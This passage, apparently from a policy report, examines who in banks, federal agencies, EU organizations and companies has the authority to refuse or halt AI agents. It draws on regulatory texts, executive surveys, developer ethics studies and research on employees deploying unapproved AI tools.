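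According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should still guide how it controls tools that the guidance doesn't cover. The agencies therefore expect banks to govern agents, but say nothing about who inside the bank should be able to refuse one.

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI, including AI agents, in particular. The request was still only planned on July 9, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consulting firm CRA. Such a request would only collect comments and would not give anyone new powers.

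By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

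On November 4 the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who look at banks' use of AI. The framework partly fills the gap in the April guidance because it is mainly about generative AI and agents, which that guidance left out. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order, and does not mean that the systems are smarter than people.

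The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow. Their strictness would depend more on what the agent can do and how closely people oversee it than on how sophisticated it is. The OCC gives an example close to the card division's case, in which a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is a sensible correction to the April text, under which the rules-based agent would not count as a model.

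The framework is vaguer about who can refuse a deployment. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the governance section in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The board and senior management may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and a bank may support this with a full inventory and "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates". That phrase allows for a veto, but a bank could satisfy it by letting the head of cards approve the card division's agent. The framework also describes people who monitor an agent with the authority and practical ability to step in, which would give them a veto after release. Nearly every sentence, however, uses "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no expectations for banks, although it shows what examiners are likely to ask about. The framework applies only to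 banks that the OCC examines.

### A named senior manager in Britain, and Singapore's proposal

CRA describes international approaches to AI risk as increasingly divergent. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles for model risk management, SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

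The PRA's definition of a model includes methods that produce qualitative output as well as those that produce numbers. The PRA also suggests that banks apply some of the same controls to complex rule-based tools that matter to the business. Banks would find it much harder to leave out an agent that decides on fee refunds under the PRA's approach than under the 2026 US text.

The more important difference is that the bank has to assign overall responsibility for its model risk framework to a named senior manager. Under British law, regulators can act against that manager personally if the bank breaks a rule in an area for which the manager is responsible and they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The senior manager does not approve every model, and the business units and model owners keep their own responsibilities. Validators should have enough standing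 to challenge effectively and enough access to the board to raise concerns. Whoever approves a model should make sure that developers act on the validators' recommendations.

This guarantees that somebody answers for the framework, but that person may not have the power to stop the card division's agent. Erwin's complaint that CISOs answer for things other people control could also apply to a British senior manager. Personal liability gives the manager a strong reason to demand the power to refuse, preferably in writing and before taking the job, but whether they get it depends on the bank. The manager may also be the wrong person to hold a veto. The PRA lets each bank choose whoever fits its structure, and a chief risk officer would have different incentives from an executive who also runs a business.

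The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published proposed guidelines on AI risk management for comment in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Boards and senior management would be responsible for overseeing AI risk. MAS would also expect institutions to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters, and maintain controls over the whole life of a system, including human oversight and change management. IMDA's separate framework for agents is voluntary advice to organizations of every kind.

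MAS guidelines generally carry no penalties of their own, but how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's view of its risk. That is more pressure than the US agencies now apply. But board oversight gives a validator little guidance on what to do when the head of cards wants to release an agent, so the bank still has to write its own rule for that.

### The federal official who has to sign

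United States federal agencies have a clearer rule for their own systems. One senior person, the *authorizing official*, accepts or refuses the risk of running a system. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, revised in 2018) sets out how that decision works.

Staff assemble a package with the security and privacy plans, independent test results and a list of weaknesses still to be fixed. The authorizing official then weighs the remaining risk and either signs an authorization, often with conditions, or denies it. A representative may do the preparation, but the official cannot delegate the signature. If the official denies authorization, a new system does not go into operation, and the agency halts a system that is already running.

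The federal rules differ from the bank rules mainly in what happens when nobody decides. A federal system needs a signature before it can run, so an official with forty packages waiting will cause a delay. A bank's control staff had the power to restrict a model, but if they were too busy to look at one that had passed validation, it would presumably stay in use. Overload therefore tends to let models through in a bank and to slow deployment in an agency, where the problem is easier to notice.

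The federal rule has two weak points for AI agents. First, the authorizing official, who usually answers for the system's work or budget, may want the system as much as the head of cards wants the refund agent. Second, the official authorizes a system as a whole. Suppose a vendor adds an agent to an office suite that the agency authorized two years ago. NIST provides for such changes through continuous monitoring and renewed authorization, but somebody at the agency has to notice the agent and recognize it as a significant change before the official reviews the suite again.

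A second official, the chief AI officer, may also have a say. In memo M-25-21 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, told each agency to name or keep one. The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, an assessment of the system's impact and human oversight. High-impact AI is roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet the minimum practices.

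The chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system, with a written explanation, and can withdraw the waiver later. OMB also let these officers certify limited pilots that do not have to follow the practices. The officer's most specific power over a single system is therefore to let it run when the rules would stop it. Refusing a waiver can still work as a veto, because a system that needs a waiver must stop without one. But this applies only to high-impact uses. For example, an agent that refunds overpaid parking fees at a national park would probably need only the authorizing official's signature.

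### A duty to suspend in EU law

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include most that judge people's creditworthiness and many that screen job applicants. Companies that violate Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Its requirements for overseers are close to the 2011 American list, but they omit an important one, that overseers be independent of the business.

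If the organization has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must notify the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. The bank regulators' texts contain nothing this strict. But the duty falls on the organization as a whole, and the article does not name an employee who may decide to suspend use. Article 14, on how suppliers design high-risk systems, comes closer to identifying such a person. It requires that overseers be able, as appropriate, to disregard or reverse the system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

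A loan officer with such a button could stop the system, but does not have a veto if the head of lending can order the officer to switch it back on an hour later. The reference to "authority" in Article 26 should count against such an order, but the Act does not define how much authority is enough, so a court or regulator would have to decide.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, many company agents will fall outside these duties. The card division's refund agent probably would, because it decides on fees and not on credit, and the online retailer's agent almost certainly would.

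### Finding out whether anyone uses the power

All these texts deal with formal authority. They can show that a bank's control staff should be able to restrict a model, or that an authorizing official may refuse a system, but not that anyone has done so. JPMorgan approved a flawed trading-risk model in January 2012, less than a year after the OCC and the Federal Reserve published their guidance.

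*Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) proposes a stricter test, mainly for the companies that build the most advanced AI. An organization that claims someone can say no should be able to give a name, a date and a number, and point to a stop that somebody has used or at least tested. By McKee's definition, control rests with someone who can spot a serious problem, contest the decision, halt the system and reverse course, and who stands to lose something by failing to act.

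By this standard, the 2011 guidance splits control among several people. Validators detect and challenge problems, control staff restrict a model's use, and the head of cards has the most to lose. McKee's last condition, having something to lose, conflicts less than it seems to with the requirement that validators have no stake in the result, because the guidance also ties validators' pay and evaluations to the quality of their reviews. A validator should gain nothing when a model passes, but should lose something when a bad one does. The federal authorizing official meets more of McKee's conditions than any one of these people, but is also responsible for the work that the system supports.

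Banks may already have some of the evidence for such a test. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank's inventory should list each model's restrictions, any exceptions to policy and the people responsible for the model. Internal auditors should check whether the limits work and whether the validators have enough standing. Researchers could use those records to find out how often control staff restricted a model, how long each restriction lasted and who lifted it. The 2026 text keeps the inventory, but it needs only enough information to understand the risks, so a bank could drop the list of restrictions.

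Outsiders rarely see these records, because banks treat them as internal and US law keeps examiners' reports on individual banks confidential. Testing the power to stop a system would be simpler than reconstructing how it has been used. The card division's bank could have control staff suspend the refund agent on a normal working day, without asking the head of cards first, and record how long it took to stop the agent and whether anyone ordered them to turn it back on.

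## What surveys of executives, security chiefs and developers report

Companies seldom publish records of the AI projects they refused or stopped, so most figures on who decides come from surveys. Security vendors, consulting firms and recruiters paid for most of these surveys. The questions were usually about who is responsible or accountable for AI. Only the consulting firm EY asked whether anyone can halt a project without approval from the board or the chief executive. None of the surveys measured how often someone overruled a refusal.

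### Who is accountable for AI

IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits security executives, asked 514 CISOs which executive has primary accountability for AI governance at their company. Hinton reports the answers by annual revenue:

| Company's revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | CIO accountable | Executive named most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
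| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | CISO |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | CIO |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

Between 15% and 19% of CISOs, depending on the size of the company, said that no single executive is accountable.

If the online retailer has revenue of $400 million, its CISO is the person most likely to be accountable for how the company governs the refund agent, though at about three-quarters of companies that size someone else or nobody is. The drop from 26% to 11% is too large to be chance, provided the CISOs who answered are typical. The further drop to 7% could easily be chance, since 7% of 73 is only five people. The chief AI officer's lead over the CIO at the largest companies is also small, at about three answers.

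These figures exclude companies without a CISO. Deloitte found that 49% of the organizations in its own survey have a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. Its sample is different, but companies without a CISO are probably numerous, and whoever handles security there may have less standing to block an agent's deployment.

Hinton also reports that 65% of the largest companies and 44% of those under $1 billion have a head of AI security, although only 18% of the largest have made it a separate job. Whoever holds the title is responsible for AI risk but does not necessarily have the right to refuse an agent. A board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI could settle a dispute between the head of sales and the CISO, but only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others have one fully in place.

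For its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), ISACA, a professional body for people who work in IT audit, security, privacy and governance, put a related question to a wider range of staff. It asked more than 3,400 people in these fields who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. The board or executives were named by 28%, the CIO or chief technology officer by 18%, and the CISO by 13%. Another 20% did not know. That is close to the share of CISOs who said that nobody is accountable, but the answers differ in meaning because an auditor may be unaware of an assignment that exists. Still, employees who do not know who is responsible for a harmful agent may not know whom to ask to stop it.

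### Why 96% and 7% can both be true

Splunk, which sells security and monitoring software, surveyed 650 CISOs around the world. Fanning writes in *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* that 96% of CISOs are now responsible for AI governance and risk management. This appears to conflict with the IANS data, in which the CISO has primary accountability at 7% of the largest companies and about 18% of companies overall.

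Several people can be responsible for something while only one is primarily accountable. Suppose the CIO, the CISO, the general counsel and the chief AI officer share responsibility for AI governance at every company, and each has primary accountability at a quarter of companies. Every CISO would then tell Splunk that they are responsible, but only 25% would tell IANS that they are primarily accountable. Splunk's category also combines governance with risk management, so a CISO who only checks AI tools for security flaws could reasonably claim responsibility. At the retailer, the CISO may have written the rules for connecting agents to the payment system while the CIO is accountable for AI as a whole.

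Neither figure measures how many CISOs can refuse an agent. Fanning, Splunk's CISO, says the job includes vetting models, which might mean rejecting some. But he also writes that the business will implement AI with or without the CISO's involvement, and that CISOs are accountable for security but have no direct authority over other teams. Splunk sells to CISOs and has a reason to describe their role as large, so these admissions are probably more informative than the 96%.

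### The CISO's boss and the chief executive

If a CISO refuses an agent, their boss is usually the first person who can overrule them. In a survey of 662 CISOs that IANS and Artico ran between April and November 2025, 64% reported to IT leaders and 36% to business leaders such as the chief executive, general counsel or chief risk officer (Hildreth, 2026, *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*).

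If the CISO reports to the CIO, a CIO who had promised the head of sales a refund agent by November could overrule the CISO without involving the chief executive. A CISO who reports to the chief executive can argue the case to someone responsible for both revenue and losses, although the chief executive may want the agent even more than the CIO does. In IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), 80% of technology executives reported having transformation mandates directly from the chief executive.

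CISOs with more senior titles are more likely to report outside IT, according to Hildreth, and such titles are becoming more common. At large enterprises, the share of CISOs with executive-level titles rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. But 52% of all the CISOs surveyed said their range of duties was no longer fully manageable. Such overload would shift real authority to the teams proposing agents, whatever the CISO's title.

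*As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, reports that 72% of 640 chief executives called themselves the main decision maker on AI in their organization, twice the share of a year earlier. BCG had asked about their "level of involvement in decision making related to AI".

The share is lower when people other than chief executives also answer. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) draws on interviews with 306 senior leaders responsible for corporate AI strategy. The chief executive made the final decision on major AI investments at 40% of their organizations, and the CIO or head of IT did at 23%. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since someone can lead on AI in general without making the final decision on each large investment, and the companies also differ. Chief executives also had a reason to present themselves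 as in charge, because half of those in BCG's survey believed their job stability depended on getting AI right.

That belief could make a chief executive either more careful or more impatient. BCG also found that 94% of organizations planned to keep investing even if AI did not pay off within a year, which suggests impatience. But both firms asked about AI in general or about major investments, so their results are weak evidence of who decides whether to deploy a single refund agent.

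About 48% of Verdantix's respondents had a chief AI officer, but only 4% named that officer as the final decision-maker. At the largest companies in the IANS survey, CISOs most often named the chief AI officer as the person accountable for AI governance. The samples are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many chief AI officers are accountable for governance without controlling spending.

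Executives in different jobs also disagree about how clear the rules are. ITPro's *CEOs and CISOs at odds over the benefits of generative AI* reports that in a survey on generative AI by NTT Data, a technology services company, 54% of CISOs called internal guidelines on responsibilities unclear, compared with 20% of chief executives. Chief executives may think a policy is clear because they have never had to settle a dispute with it. CISOs find the gaps when they decide whether to refuse a particular tool, but they may also call the guidelines unclear because they want more authority.

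The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that three in four boards had approved major AI investments, while 48% had not set expectations for AI governance. If a board has approved the money but set no limits, the head of sales can cite its decision in an argument with the CISO, who has no board decision to cite in response.

### Accountable for systems that other people control

Two-thirds of the technology executives in the IBM study said they are accountable for outcomes in systems they do not fully control. The IBM Institute for Business Value and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 executives between January and April 2026, mostly at large organizations, with an average of about 33,500 employees. The result is not very surprising, because hardly anyone fully controls a system that runs on another company's cloud. Seventy percent made the more specific complaint that teams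 deploy technology faster than IT can track it.

IBM argues that human approval cannot keep up with AI agents, and that companies should build limits into their systems instead. The organizations in its study expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than when they answered. If that growth takes a year, an average organization would add about 460 agents, or nine a week. Two people could review them all, spending a full day on each. The study also found that companies replace AI models after only about 14 months. If each agent needed another day of review whenever its model was replaced, the organization would need about seven reviewers in total, which one with 33,500 people could afford.

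IBM's argument is much stronger for individual actions than for deployments, because each agent may make hundreds or thousands of decisions a day. A company could realistically have someone approve every deployment, but not every refund. It could still have a person approve refunds above $200 and let the payment system enforce the other limits.

IBM, which sells software for governing AI, also reports that organizations with control built into their systems deploy 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance, and have 18% higher operating margins. But those organizations may be larger or better at technology, which could explain both differences.

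HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security, reported in March that 73% of survey respondents had seen internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. This could mean anything from a long dispute to a single disagreement. The number of respondents is also uncertain, because HiddenLayer's announcement gives 250 IT and security leaders, while the web page for its report, *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), refers to more than 500 security professionals.

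Fear of blame may make agents harder to stop. In the same survey, 53% admitted withholding reports of breaches because they feared a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. If an analyst at the retailer kept quiet about fraudulent refunds for this reason, the person able to shut down the agent would learn of the problem late. Holding one executive personally responsible for every failure could cause the same delay if that executive's staff hesitate to report bad news.

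### Who can halt a project

EY's survey question comes closest to asking about a veto. Atomik Research surveyed 500 business leaders online between January 30 and February 17 for EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026). All were directors or more senior staff in the US technology industry, at organizations with at least 5,000 employees. Half said that their company's leader of AI governance or ethics has "full independent authority" to stop a project that fails established safety and ethics guardrails, even if the project is a high priority or brings in revenue. Another 42% said that the board or chief executive must intervene or approve the decision to stop such a project.

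Independent authority is therefore common on paper in this industry, but EY's figures cannot show that it is the more common arrangement, because a gap of about eight points could be chance even in a random sample of 500. The technology industry is also unusual, and a hospital or mid-sized retailer may have no AI governance leader.

Some of the leaders in the 50% may not have a full veto. Their authority covers projects that fail established guardrails, so their power depends on who writes the guardrails and who judges whether a project has failed them. If the retailer had no rule about total payouts, the refund agent would pass. EY's figures also don't show whether the chief executive can restart a project that someone else has halted. The respondents mostly described their colleagues' authority, which they may know only from a policy document. In the same survey, 85% said their organization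 puts speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting.

The 50% figure might be too high, since few directors like to say that their company lacks an independent check. EY's interests probably did not inflate it, because the firm sells governance advice and would gain more from finding that nobody can stop a project.

A leader with this authority can use it only on projects they know about. EY's respondents said that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight. WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026) found that, among organizations using or piloting agents, fewer than one in five said that all their agents were formally inventoried and approved by security. The Harris Poll conducted the survey in spring 2026 with 300 senior decision-makers, 100 of them top executives and the rest vice presidents. The result suggests that teams can deploy agents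 without security approval, although a company with 200 approved agents and one forgotten pilot would also be unable to say that all its agents were approved.

Security teams say they slow agent projects down. Apono, which sells access controls, had an independent firm survey 250 senior security professionals in December 2025, at organizations with 250 or more employees. Mitchell (2026), in *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out*, reports that 98% said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or narrowed their scope. That includes 77% who reported a moderate slowdown or extra scrutiny and 21% who reported significant delay or reduced scope.

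Such a high figure is unsurprising, because a single extra review step was enough to count. Mitchell reports no answers in which a project was refused. The 98% would include a CISO who made sales wait two weeks and then approved the refund agent unchanged, as well as one who cut the agent's payment limit from $500 to $20, which is much closer to a veto.

In Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, 93% of leaders say governance constraints keep AI initiatives from reaching production at least occasionally, which is some evidence that projects do stop. Practitioners were three times as likely as leaders to say that governance almost always blocks projects. They may be right, since they see small projects fail that leaders never hear about, or they may blame governance for projects that had other faults. The comparison is also hard to interpret without the underlying shares,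 which could be 2% and 6% or 20% and 60%. Zapier sells automation software and criticizes manual review, while Apono sells a faster way of granting access, so both benefit if readers think that today's reviews delay projects.

A security team that often blocks projects may see fewer of them. KPMG partner Michael Isensee comments in the firm's *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey* (2026) that many companies still see the CISO as a "business blocker" and that projects then go ahead without the CISO. KPMG surveyed 310 security leaders at large US organizations, but this is Isensee's own view, not a survey result. His view fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that subordinates withhold information from a superior who is likely to overrule them.

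### Pressure to approve

Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) comes closest to a count of overrides. Sapio Research surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision makers in Asia-Pacific, North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa for Trend Micro, which sells security software. Of these, 67% had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns, and one in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand.

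Trend Micro's wording leaves it unclear whether this is one in seven of all respondents (about 14%) or one in seven of those who felt pressure (about 10% of all respondents). It is also unclear who did the overriding, because two different situations could produce the same answer. If the chief executive ordered the refund agent released after the CISO had refused, the CISO lacked a veto, but if the CISO had serious doubts and signed anyway because the holidays were coming, the CISO had a veto and did not use it.

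The figure also doesn't show how often refusals hold, which would require both the number of refusals and the number reversed. A CISO who refused 40 agents in a year and was overruled on two could report an override, and so could one who refused a single agent and was overruled. A better survey would ask how many agents the respondent refused or stopped in the past year, how many of those went ahead anyway, and who made that decision.

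Respondents were even less sure about stopping a system already in use. In ISACA's poll, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, though they may not have tested this, and 7% said it would take longer. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* adds that 39% did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Some of ISACA's respondents, such as privacy specialists, would not normally do this work, so their not knowing does not prove that their companies lack a procedure, and it is less worrying than it would be among staff on duty during an incident.

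About 40% of organizations in the Trend Micro survey supported introducing a "kill switch" for AI systems, and nearly half were unsure. People who have never had to stop an agent may see the switch as another way for a useful system to fail. Only 36% of ISACA respondents said that humans at their organizations approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, so at many companies shutdown may be the main veto left after release.

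IANS and Artico's survey of 113 CISOs in April and May 2026 also provides some data on whether more control goes with better results. It compared CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic. According to Naidu's *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership's AI Risk Understanding*, 74% of the optimists reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. 81% of the optimists owned the AI security budget, compared with half of the pessimists.

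Controlling the budget might well help, since it lets a CISO pay for tests instead of relying on the vendor's claims. But well-run companies may both give their CISOs more control and have fewer problems, and optimistic CISOs may describe everything more favorably. The survey measured expectations, so it cannot show whether these companies lost less money.

### Whether developers can refuse

Research on developers comes mostly from universities, which don't sell security products. It deals with ethical objections to software in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI agents. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about them. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

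Most of the tactics they describe let an engineer avoid the work without stopping the project. Some asked for another assignment, and one said that this did not kill the project. Others resigned. One turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and then wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. A few did something similar. One engineer who was asked to build a tool for getting past spam filters deliberately made a poor one, and another pretended to finish a task.

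This kind of sabotage gives a developer some real authority without any formal authority, and managers may never notice. It would be a poor safeguard for the refund agent, because a developer who secretly weakened the agent might leave out the payment cap as easily as the payment tool, and nobody would have checked that choice.

Open refusal sometimes worked. An engineer on hospital software refused to rush out an update that might endanger patients and told a manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered the update. In another case, a client canceled a project after the contractor working on it quit. An engineer worried about facial identification, which picks a person out of many possible matches, persuaded his managers to work on verifying a single claimed identity instead. He argued that the team had too few people for the harder task.

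Others had less success. One engineer objected that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people certain insurance, and proposed sending borderline cases for a further check. The client told him to build it as specified, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Widder and colleagues found that concerns about a bug were easier to resolve than concerns about a whole product or business. A developer at the retailer could probably get the refund agent's payment cap fixed, but would find it much harder to persuade the company not to automate refunds.

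Money and immigration status also affected who could refuse. Engineers with savings or no dependents found it easier to refuse, while those on US work visas might have to leave the country if they did not find another job quickly. Some engineers found a friendly boss harder to confront. The study cannot show how common any of this is, because people with ethical concerns chose to take part, and Widder and colleagues do not claim that it can.

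Two other studies suggest that developers have some influence but little support. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they have some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often do not realize how many ethical decisions they make. For example, a developer who sets the refund agent's limit at $500 because that was the default has made a decision about risk without noticing.

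Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) asked more directly about power in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, a survey of 217 software practitioners. They asked practitioners who had noticed ethical issues in their employer's software, "did you have the ability to intervene?" They also asked how often raising a concern with senior colleagues had influenced the final product. They conclude that practitioners often lack the support they need. Women, people of color and disabled people reported concerns more often and felt more able to act on them. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and only 37% were software developers. The rest included testers, data scientists and project managers.

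IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a newer paper by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Of 421 developers surveyed in 2024, 74% said they would implement a feature that restricts certain human freedoms, such as a security feature that surveils citizens. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Developers may act differently when a manager is waiting than they say they would in an imagined case, and they would probably comply more often.

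Even if about a quarter of developers would refuse such a task, a manager can nearly always find someone to do it. If five developers could each do the work, and each would independently agree with probability 0.74, the chance that all five refuse is about 0.1%. As in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, one approval is enough. Developers would be much more likely to block the task if they refused together, as one of Widder's interviewees suggested, or if only one of them could do the work.

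Engineers may also be less willing to take that risk than they were. One of Widder's interviewees said in 2022 that every developer he knew had kept working through the 2008 financial crisis, and that this gave the profession a duty to be stubborn about ethics. In February 2026, Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers now feared they might not find another job if they lost theirs.

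## AI tools and agents used without approval

A veto can stop only the agents that people submit for approval. Suppose the retailer's CISO turns down the refund agent in October. A support clerk with 60 complaints waiting could still open a personal account with an agent service, connect the work mailbox and let the agent answer customers. The company would then have an agent in its mail system despite the CISO's refusal. This is *shadow AI*, meaning AI tools or agents that people use at work without the required approval. The older term *shadow IT* covers any technology that people use this way. If only the harmful proposals skip review, a second reviewer can do more harm than good, so a veto's value depends heavily on how easily people can avoid it.

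### What research on shadow IT found

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 scientific works published since 2000. It distinguishes shadow IT, which business units hide from the IT department, from business-managed IT, which units run themselves with the IT department's knowledge. A refund spreadsheet that a sales team built in secret would be shadow IT, but would become business-managed IT if the IT department found it and let the team keep it.

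The two causes discussed most often, each in 41% of the works, were official systems that did not do what staff needed and a poor fit between IT and the business, for example when IT demanded extensive documentation even for a small pilot. Employees' own ambition and their colleagues' example appeared in 30%, and slow IT departments in 21%. A lack of restrictions appeared in only 12%, and employees' ignorance of the rules or the consequences of breaking them in 8%. These percentages show how often researchers discussed a cause, which may differ from how often it occurs in practice. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and case studies, and only five works used experiments.

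Some employees use shadow IT without intending to break a rule. In one study in the review, four of nine organizations had no policy that would cover it. In another, 80% of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. Similarly, when a CISO refuses an agent in a meeting with the head of sales, the employees who would use it may not hear about the decision.

Improving the official tools may not stop people from using unapproved ones. In one study included in the review, users of shadow systems found the mandatory system just as useful as non-users did. A faster refund screen might therefore do little to keep the clerk from using a personal agent.

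The results of shadow IT were mixed. A third of the works reported higher productivity, and a quarter reported innovation. Employees at one company secretly built a web platform that sales representatives and engineers used for construction drawings, scheduling and cost calculations. Another third of the works described security or privacy risks, and 15% warned that a system might stop working when the one or two people who understood it left. In one study, all ten IT managers interviewed mentioned security threats, compared with four of the ten business managers. This somewhat supports giving a veto to someone outside the business units, although IT managers also have a stake in this because they lose influence when staff bypass them.

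### How an agent gets access without passing a gate

When a clerk signs up for an AI tool on a free plan with a personal email address, procurement sees no contract and finance sees no invoice. The security team could block the service's website on company devices, but not on the clerk's own phone.

Next, the agent asks to connect to the work mailbox. The mail provider shows a consent screen listing the permissions the agent is requesting, such as reading and sending messages, and the clerk clicks "Allow". The provider issues a token, a string of characters that lets the agent into the mailbox at any hour without the clerk's password. The CIO's staff, who run the mail system, could have prevented this by allowing tokens only for approved applications. The clerk's click would then have sent a request to an administrator.

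The agent also needs access to the payment system to pay refunds. Some systems let users create a key, which is a password for software, and the clerk could paste one into the agent's settings. Unless the key has an expiry date, it may keep working after the clerk leaves the company. Finance, which controls the payment system, could have limited who creates keys. The identity team could have made them expire, or issued keys that can look up an order but not pay anyone. James Simcox, the operations and product chief at the payments company Equals Money, says in Prince (2026), *How C-Suite Leaders Are Taming Shadow AI*, that a frustrated employee who cannot get an AI tool to work may get past such limits by letting it use an administrator account.

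Some agents need neither a token nor a key. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, can operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, so it can click through a payment system as a clerk would. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work*, writes that people can teach some personal agents to use older web applications by showing them how. The staff who manage company laptops could block installed agents by allowing only approved programs to run. The identity team could block agents that run on their own computers in the cloud by refusing any login that does not come from a company device.

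A team leader in sales could also switch on an agent that a vendor has added to the retailer's help-desk program in an update. The lawyer read that vendor's contract three years ago, before the agent existed. Procurement could have required the vendor to give notice of new AI features, and the program's administrator could have kept them off by default. But if the administrator works in sales, nobody outside sales has a say. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, lists quiet upgrades by existing providers as one of three forms of shadow AI in its summary of a note by the research firm Gartner. The other two are employees' productivity tools and developers' unapproved extensions.

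Nearly all of these controls work only if somebody set them up before the clerk tried to use an agent. Whoever chooses the default settings for mail, payments and laptops therefore holds the veto, and may never have thought about AI agents. As with bank models and federal systems, the default also determines whether agents get through or the clerk has to wait when the security team is overloaded.

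### What monitoring software records

Telemetry is data that software collects automatically about activity on company accounts, devices and networks. It can reveal AI use that employees would not admit to in a survey, but it misses activity that the software doesn't monitor.

The most recent figures concern two personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Associated Press' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine that holds both the agent and the user's data, so scanning an employee's laptop for unapproved programs would probably miss it. Lorica cites telemetry from the security company Jazz Security in which Muse touched corporate data at 6% of companies on the day it launched and 39% within six weeks, even though a security flaw had become public in the meantime. Dots reached 18% of companies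 in two weeks, helped by its launch inside ChatGPT, which 85% of companies had already approved.

Hardly any company could have reviewed Muse on its first day, so the 6% is almost certainly use without approval. The 39% is harder to interpret, because some companies may have approved Muse by then, and a company counts even if only one employee used it. The speed of adoption is the more useful finding, because a security team that takes six weeks to review a new agent may be deciding about something its colleagues already use.

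Other telemetry mostly covers chatbots. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai acquired, found that 47% of AI conversations at companies went through personal identities instead of company-managed accounts. Some of those employees may have had permission, but the company cannot close a personal account or read its history, so it cannot shut the tool down later.

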